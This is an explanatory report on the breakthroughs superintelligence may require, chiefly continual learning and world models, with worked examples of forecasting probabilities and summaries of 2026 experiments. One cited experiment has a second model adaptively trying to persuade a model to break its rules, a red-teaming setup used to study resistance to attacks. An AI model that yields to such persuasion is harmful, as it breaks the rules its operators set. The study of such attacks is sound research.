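# The breakthroughs superintelligence may require, and how forecasters weigh research that has not yet succeeded

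## What counts as superintelligence, a breakthrough and a forecast

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but many of the largest AI organisations are working towards it, or towards the human-level stage before it. Some researchers expect larger and better-trained versions of today's systems to reach superintelligence. Others think something is missing, such as a way for a model to keep learning after its release, and that someone must first discover how to supply it. If they are right, a forecast of superintelligence is partly a forecast of a discovery, which raises the general problem of what probability to give a goal that depends on a discovery nobody has made.

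### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Which breakthroughs are needed depends on how capable the system must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues), a Google DeepMind report first posted in June 2026, describes two levels. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the first AGI would be well above human level on many tasks. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaGo does not qualify as ASI because it is superhuman at only one board game.

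To show how high this standard is, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Other writers require only that a system outperform the best individual humans. A system could meet that lower standard years before the higher one, so forecasters who agree about the technology can still give dates for "superintelligence" that are years apart.

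Many of the best-known sceptical claims are about human-level AI, not superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that developers would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The same article reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

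Superintelligence in the DeepMind sense includes everything an AGI can do, so it needs every ingredient that AGI needs. Anyone who accepts Hassabis's 50% chance that AGI needs a new idea should therefore put the chance for superintelligence at 50% or more. It could be higher than 50% because current methods might reach human level and then stall. But Genewein and colleagues think that millions of fast AGI copies working together might amount to a superintelligence with no new ideas beyond those AGI needs.

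LeCun's sentence applies less well, because it is only about scaling, and developers already do much else. The inference also weakens under the looser definition, because a system might need far more experience than a human to learn a task and still beat the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Transformer article illustrates this difference in learning with a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 50 supervised hours, and the driving company Waymo, whose AI has covered more than 200 million miles.

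### How developers build a current model

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the largest have a trillion or more. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It relates each piece of a text to the pieces before it.

Building one starts with pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous body of human-made text and have it predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

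The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. At first this mostly meant that people rated answers and the training made highly rated behaviour more likely. Increasingly, developers set tasks with checkable answers, such as programs that must pass tests or proofs that software can verify, and reward the attempts that pass. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use. But most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, according to the news site Transformer, and the rewards mainly refine how it reasons with that knowledge.

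Then the developers fix the weights, which stay the same until the developers train the model again. During a conversation with a user, the model can use whatever text it has in front of it, and outside software can store notes and supply them later, but neither changes the weights.

Finally, a trained model can do better when it uses more computation when answering. It can write out long reasoning before it answers, produce many candidate answers and select one, search documents, or run code. Genewein and colleagues note that these gains level off fairly quickly in today's models as computation increases.

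### Evolution or paradigm shift

A breakthrough is a research advance that current methods lack and that neither scaling them up nor routine improvement would produce. Genewein and colleagues see a relatively broad consensus that the recipe above, as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI. They divide the possible additions into evolutions of current methods and paradigm shifts.

Evolutions extend the recipe, and large research communities are already working on them with frontier-scale models. Examples include near-unlimited context, working memory and continual learning, which means acquiring lasting skills during use without losing old ones. Genewein and colleagues expect AGI to require some of these. A paradigm shift replaces the basic architecture or training procedure, for example by starting training with rewards instead of text prediction, or by moving to hardware that imitates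 the spikes of biological neurons. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts and their effects nearly impossible to predict. A breakthrough need not be a paradigm shift, since a working method of continual learning might leave the transformer in place.

The distinction is useful but imprecise. The number of people working on an idea does not measure how far it departs from current practice. The DeepMind report lists explicit representations of world models, which predict how a situation will change, as an example of a possible paradigm shift, but it lists robust internal world models as a research direction within the current paradigm. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training environments for AI agents, uses a wider category of paradigm shift that covers additions as well as replacements, including world models, new architectures and search at the time of use. As a result, Mamba,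 an architecture that handles long texts with less computation than the transformer, counts as a paradigm shift in *Grounded Scaling* and as an evolution in the DeepMind report.

Past advances are just as hard to classify as breakthroughs or evolutions. The transformer replaced the recurrent networks that had dominated language processing, and Genewein and colleagues call it a breakthrough. But it kept layered neural networks, gradient descent and the prediction of text, so someone who dates the paradigm from the neural networks of 2012 can reasonably call it an evolution. Its importance also became clear only later, when developers found how much transformers improved with size.

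The reasoning models of 2024 are even harder to classify. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with rewards to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Performance on hard mathematics and programming jumped, though the architecture stayed the same and the gain did not come from a bigger network. Genewein and colleagues count this use of extra computation as part of the current paradigm, but *Grounded Scaling* lists search at the time of use under paradigm shifts.

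Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster said that language models needed a new idea before they could reason well, and another said that existing methods would get there. After o1, both could claim to have been right. A claim that "current methods" will or will not suffice therefore needs a date and a list of those methods. Otherwise, each new advance can be counted as a current method. Better benchmark scores do not show whether an advance required a new idea. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or in budget, and suspect that benchmark curves cannot answer that.

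### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

The strongest models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models have also solved well-known open problems in mathematics. They do less well on everyday research work. OpenAI estimates that in October its coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra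 at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task within a year. The gap most likely exists because benchmark tasks tend to come with full instructions and a checkable answer, which real work often lacks. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that METR-based extrapolations imply are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

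### Base rates, conditional probabilities and arrival rates

A hypothetical example from outside AI illustrates the probability terms. A government wants to rid its cattle of a disease within ten years, and its officials believe this will require a vaccine that nobody has developed yet.

They begin with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Veterinary researchers have looked for vaccines against 20 comparable diseases and found one within ten years for 8 of them, so the base rate is 40%. But that figure depends on which diseases the officials count as comparable. If they count only diseases caused by parasites, they might find 1 success in 6, or 17%, and they can't tell from the arithmetic which list is right.

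Even if researchers find a vaccine within the ten years, it may not reach the herds in time, so the officials put the chance of clearing the disease by the deadline at 75% in that case. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of finding a vaccine gives 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. But the officials may be wrong that they need a vaccine. If there is a 20% chance that quarantine alone would clear the disease in time, the overall probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, so a modest doubt about whether the vaccine is necessary raises the forecast by almost half.

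An arrival rate is the chance per year that the discovery comes, given that it has not come yet. If the rate is constant, a 40% chance over ten years corresponds to about 5% a year, because a 95% chance of no discovery each year compounds to about 60% over ten years. Over twenty years the chance is 64% rather than 80%, because the second decade's 40% applies only to the 60% of cases in which the first decade passes without the discovery.

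The arrival rate may not stay constant. Suppose the officials start out thinking it equally likely that a vaccine is feasible, with a 10% chance of arriving each year, or that no vaccine is possible. Their arrival rate for the first year is then 5%. Ten years then pass without success. This had a 35% chance of happening if a vaccine is feasible and was certain if it is not, so the probability of feasibility falls from 50% to 26% and the arrival rate for the next year falls to 2.6%. More laboratories or better instruments would raise the rate again. AI research has both long-unsolved problems and fast-growing effort, so its rate could plausibly rise or fall.

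### Three questions inside one forecast

*Is the step necessary?* LeCun and Hassabis were addressing this question for AGI. It is hard to show that a step is necessary, because that means ruling out every other route, including the one through large groups of AGI copies. Refuting the claim is easier and takes only one system that succeeds without the step. Theory has not settled the question. Genewein and colleagues find some mathematical support for the idea that prediction combined with planning could be enough to reach superintelligence, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

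Someone can be sure that AI needs a new idea and still expect it next year. How soon it comes depends largely on how much AI itself speeds up the search. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If that judgement is what limits progress, faster coding will speed up the discovery of new ideas much less than it increases the output of code.

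*How long after the missing step would superintelligence follow?* The transformer was invented five years before ChatGPT brought it to a mass public in 2022, and nobody has built a superintelligence since. The next delay could be far shorter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled over a year, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But Genewein and colleagues point out that training runs, chip production and physical experiments take time however fast the researchers think. AI that speeds up research would shorten both the wait for a missing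 step and the wait after it, so a forecaster cannot estimate the two delays independently.

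## The case that AI must learn continually from its own experience

Continual learning is one of the best-known breakthroughs that superintelligence may require, since a model with fixed weights loses what it works out on one job unless somebody writes it down. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Richard Sutton, Khurram Javed, David Silver and Steven Byrnes have made the case at greater length, though their arguments are not all the same.

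### The big world hypothesis

Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, has started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any simulator an engineer could build, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation. The agent has to keep revising it, they say, because the most useful approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening there.

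Sutton and Javed conclude that training in advance cannot replace learning on the job, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Suppose a repair robot can store the quirks of 1,000 machines, and its possible customers own a million. If the manufacturer fills that memory before delivery, it covers 0.1% of the machines, and ten times the memory would cover only 1%. A robot that can overwrite its memory can instead store the quirks of the 1,000 machines in the factory where it now works.

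In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) similarly criticise reinforcement learning theory for treating learning as something an agent finishes. The theory usually aims at an optimal policy, a rule of behaviour that needs no further change once the agent has found it.

The big world hypothesis is a good argument that a capable agent must adapt, but a weaker argument that it must do so by changing its weights, since the robot could also look up each machine in a database.

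Sutton outlines his own design, Oak, in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. All of its parts learn continually. The system also learns a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far one update moves that weight. Oak is meant to build up abstract knowledge in five steps. A household robot might first construct a feature, such as "the door is open". It would then set itself the subtask of making that feature true, learn a routine that does so, and learn a model of what the routine leads to. Finally, it would plan with that model, so it could plan to go through a door without planning each movement of its hand. Sutton presents this as a vision, and nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of a language model.

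The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton also argues that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. That claim fits poorly with the open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026. Sutton could answer that mathematics is a special case because software can check a proof.

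### Learning without human data

Silver led the work on AlphaGo and left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). He raised over $1 billion in April. Two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining.

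He objects to the source of the data. *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay on his views, traces the fullest statement of this objection to a 2025 chapter by Silver and Sutton, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". A model that learns from human text has little to copy on questions where people are ignorant or wrong. An agent that learns by acting produces its own data, and the data improve as the agent improves.

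Silver has strong evidence for this from games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had trained on human games. AlphaZero later learned chess in much the same way and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

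A board game has an unambiguous winner and exact rules that let a computer simulate it millions of times, while running a hospital has neither. Silver's programme includes simulated experience, so it depends on good simulators, but Sutton and Javed think the world is too big to simulate well. AlphaZero also kept its weights fixed after training, so its success supports learning from experience but does not show that a system must keep learning after release.

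### Byrnes on the brain's learning algorithm

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks people learn by a different kind of algorithm from the one that produces a language model. In his view, the brain runs reinforcement learning throughout life and changes its connections as it goes. Sutton and Andrew Barto gave a mathematical description of one reinforcement learning method, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. According to Transformer, this method also drives the brain's dopamine system.

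The method compares successive predictions. Let *V* be the reward an agent expects from its current situation, *r* the reward it receives on the next step, and *V′* the reward it expects after that. The agent updates *V* to *V* + α(*r* + *V′* − *V*), where α is a small step size. (Many versions also discount later rewards.) Say a chess player rates a position at 10 points, makes a move that earns no immediate reward, and now expects 14. With α = 0.1, the rating of the earlier position rises to 10.4, so the player has learned something before the game is over and without a teacher.

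Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitating people cannot teach a model to learn continually. A brain learns by changing its connections over millions of steps, and a model with frozen weights would have to reproduce that learning using only the temporary values it computes as it reads.

Byrnes illustrates the point with an experiment that he says nobody has run. It would train a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context, the text it receives as input. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A student starting with the same books would understand none of the material at first. After some weeks, a sentence about eigenvectors would make sense to her because her brain had changed, whereas the model would process that sentence with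 the same weights every time.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

If lasting learning has to happen in the weights, the obvious solution is to keep training the model after release. The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, and gradient descent changes them to reduce the error on the current examples, even if that makes the network worse at others.

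A model with two weights shows how learning a new task can spoil an old one. Let the output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Task A has inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2, which the model has learned to give by setting both weights to 1. Task B has inputs (1, 0) and correct answer 3. Training on B raises *w*₁ to 3 but leaves *w*₂ at 1, because *w*₂ is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the output. The model now solves B, but its answer to A has changed from 2 to 4.

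Forgetting was avoidable here, since the weights 3 and −1 solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of A and B would have found them. Many remedies therefore replay old examples alongside new ones. Others penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze the old weights and add new ones. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on a method for moving information from context into weights, points out that even freezing does not fully prevent forgetting, because new parts of the network can change the inputs that the frozen parts receive.

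Researchers described the problem of new training erasing earlier learning in 1989, but it may matter less for today's models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, notes that developers already train language models in several different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. It attributes the models' ability to retain earlier learning partly to size, because different tasks interfere less in wider networks, and partly to pretraining. The evidence on size is mixed, since *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which larger language models forgot more. Developers can also choose and mix the data for each stage, whereas a model that learns on the job must learn from whatever data it encounters.

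### Why long training can stop a network from learning

Loss of plasticity is the reverse problem, in which old learning makes new learning harder. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training makes that sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and gradient descent cannot correct it because small changes to its weights no longer affect the error. Other weights may grow so large that an ordinary update barely changes them, and units may come to duplicate one another. A new network begins with small, varied random weights, and long training can remove that variety. In line with this, *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep networks made only of linear units keep their plasticity. But these networks can represent only linear relationships, so they are not a practical substitute.

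The main demonstration is by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, posted as *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and published in *Nature* in 2024. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to train a network on thousands of small tasks in sequence, each of which required it to tell a different pair of object types apart. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except those of its output layer. It classified 89% of test images correctly on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a linear network, so its extra layers were no longer helping it learn.

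Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, calculated by multiplying the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. At regular intervals, it picks the least useful units, excluding those too new to have become useful. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb the network's current answers. If a layer has 1,000 units and the replacement rate is one in 100,000 per step, the program resets one unit every 100 steps. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the experiments.

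The tests scored each network only on its current pair of objects, so they measured learning and not memory. They therefore do not establish Sutton's claim that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Resetting little-used units might erase a rarely needed skill. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that layer normalisation and weight decay, common techniques that keep a network's internal values or weights from growing too large, also reduce loss of plasticity, and language models often use both.

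Newer work on language models suggests that fixing one problem in continual learning can worsen another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three unrelated subjects in a row. Self-distillation, which trains each new version to stay close to the previous one, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting score on all three. The same method did badly when the model was given facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, and the model's score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning did better on the changed facts, but it failed when the model was rewarded for predicting share prices, where the signal was mostly noise.

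### How much experience people and machines need

A system could learn continually but very slowly. Data efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, is therefore a separate question.

If the teenager in the earlier comparison with Waymo averaged 30 miles an hour while learning, Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far. This ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, because the teenager had already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and Waymo's mileage counts all the driving its cars have done, not the minimum they needed to learn from. The ratio for language is similar. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. This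 comparison also overstates the difference, because Llama 3 knows far more facts than any 13-year-old.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying problem is poor generalisation. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He argued that current models are like a more extreme version of the first student. Developers train them on many problems that resemble the tests, so they score well but make strange mistakes in ordinary use.

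One reply is that evolution gave people a head start, and that pretraining makes up for it. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. If people also learn those quickly, they probably have a better general method of learning. The inference is reasonable, but it does not identify the method or show that a machine needs the same one.

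Neural networks can learn quickly, at least in narrow settings. EfficientZero, a 2021 system that plans with a learned model of the game, exceeded the median human score on a set of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. But Atari games are simple, and a program can play them without risk.

For language models, the most direct measurement comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, who built six kinds of task with a hidden structure that a model could not know from its training. In one, a model answers 40 questions about a database with misleading table names, and someone reorganises the database halfway through. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

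gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had an average gain of 25.4%. On a task with a maximum score of 1, that gain would raise a score of 0.40 without experience to about 0.55. The same system learned almost nothing in a task about disease studies, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The researchers tested only learning through context, not changes to the weights.

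### Notes, long contexts and retraining as substitutes

Many people at the leading companies expect to solve continual learning without a new kind of learning algorithm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it might be "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

The simplest reply is that an AI can keep learning without changing its weights. A long context can hold an agent's whole recent history, and written notes can preserve the useful parts for longer. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) trains a model once to classify new items by comparing them with stored examples, then freezes it. The operator teaches it a new category by adding examples to the store, and it keeps its old skills because nothing overwrites the weights. For knowledge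 that should last longer, developers can train the next model on what the current one has learned. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that notes, retrieval and regular distillation into the weights might together be enough, and that the main barriers might be cost and the difficulty of maintaining different weights for different users.

One commenter on Byrnes's post makes a theoretical case for this reply, arguing that a long context can substitute for changing the weights. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to produce the next one. If it worked out what a matrix is and wrote a clear explanation, later steps could use that explanation much as they use the weights.

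Byrnes answers that the stored results are too shallow. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and the early layers have no access to what the later layers computed for previous tokens. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires other ideas. If none of these is in the weights, the model has to rebuild the whole chain in a single pass through the stack, and do so again for every token. The commenter replies that written reasoning avoids this limit, because a conclusion from the last layer is fed back to the first layer as text. Byrnes considers that text just another page of the textbook. They disagree about how much understanding a few well-chosen sentences can give a model whose weights never change, and neither has data on this.

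Agents that rely on written memory can also lose information or misapply what they have learned. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which agents lost 60% of the facts in their context when they compressed it to save space. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule that was learned from one family of bugs and does harm when it is added to prompts for unrelated ones. In the three-subject experiment with Qwen3-8B, a method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the method moved on to biology. In the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, the full history generally did better than specialised memory systems, some of which preserved outdated beliefs.

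A harder benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), sets 120 professional tasks with five levels each, where later levels build on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The agents keep notes, but their weights stay fixed. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores are only limited evidence about learning, because an agent can fail a level simply because the work is hard, and the main results include no comparison between each agent and a copy without memory.

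Douglas's prediction had little published support by late 2026. In July, *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still described lifelong memory without full retraining as one of the field's central open problems. The companies may have better methods that they have not published.

### Experiments that compare context with weights

To test whether notes can replace weight changes, researchers need to give the same model the same sequence of tasks and vary only where it stores what it learns. At least two groups did this in 2026 and got opposite results.

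Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. Fallah and colleagues used the similar-sized Qwen3-8B on a single problem that kept changing. The model had to follow complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting its attacks as the first model improved.

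| Average success rate | No learning | Context only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues: four work settings | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Fallah and colleagues: resisting attacks | 27.2% | 24.1% | 75.2% | not tested |

The figures are for the best method of each kind, and results depend heavily on the method. The weight-update method that reached 75.2% against attacks, a form of self-distillation, scored 27.1% by itself in the four work settings, slightly worse than no learning.

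The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that the tasks required different things. In the work settings, the model mostly needed facts about its surroundings, such as how a program's functions behave, and it could reread those. Resisting attacks required changing a habit, which examples in the context did not do. Mirtaheri and colleagues recorded behaviour that fits this explanation. Models with their history in context looked things up far less, but they also began to submit database answers without testing them. Adding weight updates restored much of the testing.

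Neither experiment settles whether superintelligence needs continual learning in the weights. Both used models far smaller than the leading ones, and neither went beyond about 100 tasks. If Sutton and Javed are right, the advantage of weight updates should grow over months of work, as the agent accumulates more experience than any context can hold. In the database setting, which had about twice as many tasks as each of the others, weight updates alone scored 33.1% and the best context method 32.7%. The difference is in the predicted direction but well within the margin of error. A convincing test would run a leading model on thousands of related tasks, with and without weight updates, to see whether the fixed-weight version stops improving first.

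Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would test a different part of the argument, whether a frozen model can learn a deep set of new ideas. It would need a control, a second copy of the model trained on the same textbooks, because if both copies failed, the cause might be the model's general ability rather than its frozen weights. Byrnes's critic agrees that current models would fail the test but thinks later ones might pass, because further reinforcement learning might teach them to write explanations that they can use themselves. The critic adds that automating AI research may not require learning of this depth, since there are still plenty of easier improvements to find using the field's existing concepts.

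## The case that AI needs a model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and what difference an action would make, and that it must learn this mostly from video and other sensor data. In his view, a language model would be learning the wrong thing even if it could keep learning indefinitely. In late 2025 he left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion the following March, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

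Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio also consider world models essential, according to Quanta Magazine, though researchers disagree about what the term covers. The main dispute is therefore whether AI can acquire a world model by predicting text or generating video, or whether it needs something closer to LeCun's method.

### Why words and pixels might be the wrong things to predict

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice the text that Meta used to train Llama 3. But one second of vision looks much like the next, so the byte count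 exaggerates how much a child learns from it. Children blind from birth also learn to reason normally, although they still learn by touching things and moving around.

His second argument is that uncertainty is harder to handle in video than in text. A language model chooses the next token from a list of perhaps 100,000 and can give each one a probability. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, since even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers. If a program must instead predict a single frame, and a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a pixel where the ball might appear is equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white). Guessing 0.5 for that pixel gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, while guessing 0 or 1 gives an average of 0.5. The program therefore learns to predict a grey smear that matches neither outcome.

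AMI Labs says generative methods have been "astonishingly successful" for language but do not work well on sensor data, much of which is unpredictable. According to IBM, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail".

Modern video generators avoid the grey smear by producing one possible future instead of an average. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of high-resolution video, and the company says the model improves with more training computation. LeCun can still object that generating every detail wastes effort, because a robot crossing a garden needs to know where the path is but not where every leaf is. According to Transformer, World Labs has said that Google's Genie 3 and one of World Labs' own earlier models produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". Some experimental evidence also favours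 LeCun. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study of video models in which training to predict made the internal representations informative about actions, but training to reconstruct the input did not.

LeCun also argues that a system that produces text one token at a time will go wrong over long stretches. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper he co-wrote, repeats this argument. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is flawless 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected. A coding agent violates the second assumption when it runs its program, sees the failure and fixes the bug.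 Some agents finish a week's software work, which shows that the formula is a poor guide to what they can do.

### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun proposed his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in 2022. It predicts a compact summary of the missing or future part of an input instead of the raw data. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, built one of the simplest versions, which has 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

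Each training example consists of two successive video frames and the action taken between them. A network called the encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, its embedding. A second network, the predictor, uses the first embedding and the action to predict the second embedding. If *z* is the real second embedding and *ẑ* is the prediction, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖². Training adjusts both networks to reduce this error. Because the predictor doesn't have to reproduce the frame itself, the encoder can discard the leaves and keep the position of the robot's hand.

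This objective has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, such as a list of zeros, the predictor is always right and the embeddings contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a penalty that pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. The program projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a bell curve. Identical embeddings would all land on one point and incur a large penalty. The full objective is

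loss = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty

Larger JEPA models often use a different safeguard. A second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, produces the targets. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that theorists have a limited understanding of why.

The operator supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder converts it into an embedding. To plan, the program generates random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead, and measures the distance from there to the goal. If embeddings had only two numbers and the goal were at (4, 1), sequences leading to (1, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 5) would end at squared distances of 9, 2 and 17 from it. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates new ones similar to them and repeats the process several times. The robot then carries out the first action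 or first few, takes a new picture and plans again.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran the best-known test of this method in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a billion-weight encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, without rewards or practice on the tasks.

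The researchers compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model. Such models learn mainly by imitating human-controlled robots, and output actions directly instead of searching for them.

| Success rate, average of two laboratories | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
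| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

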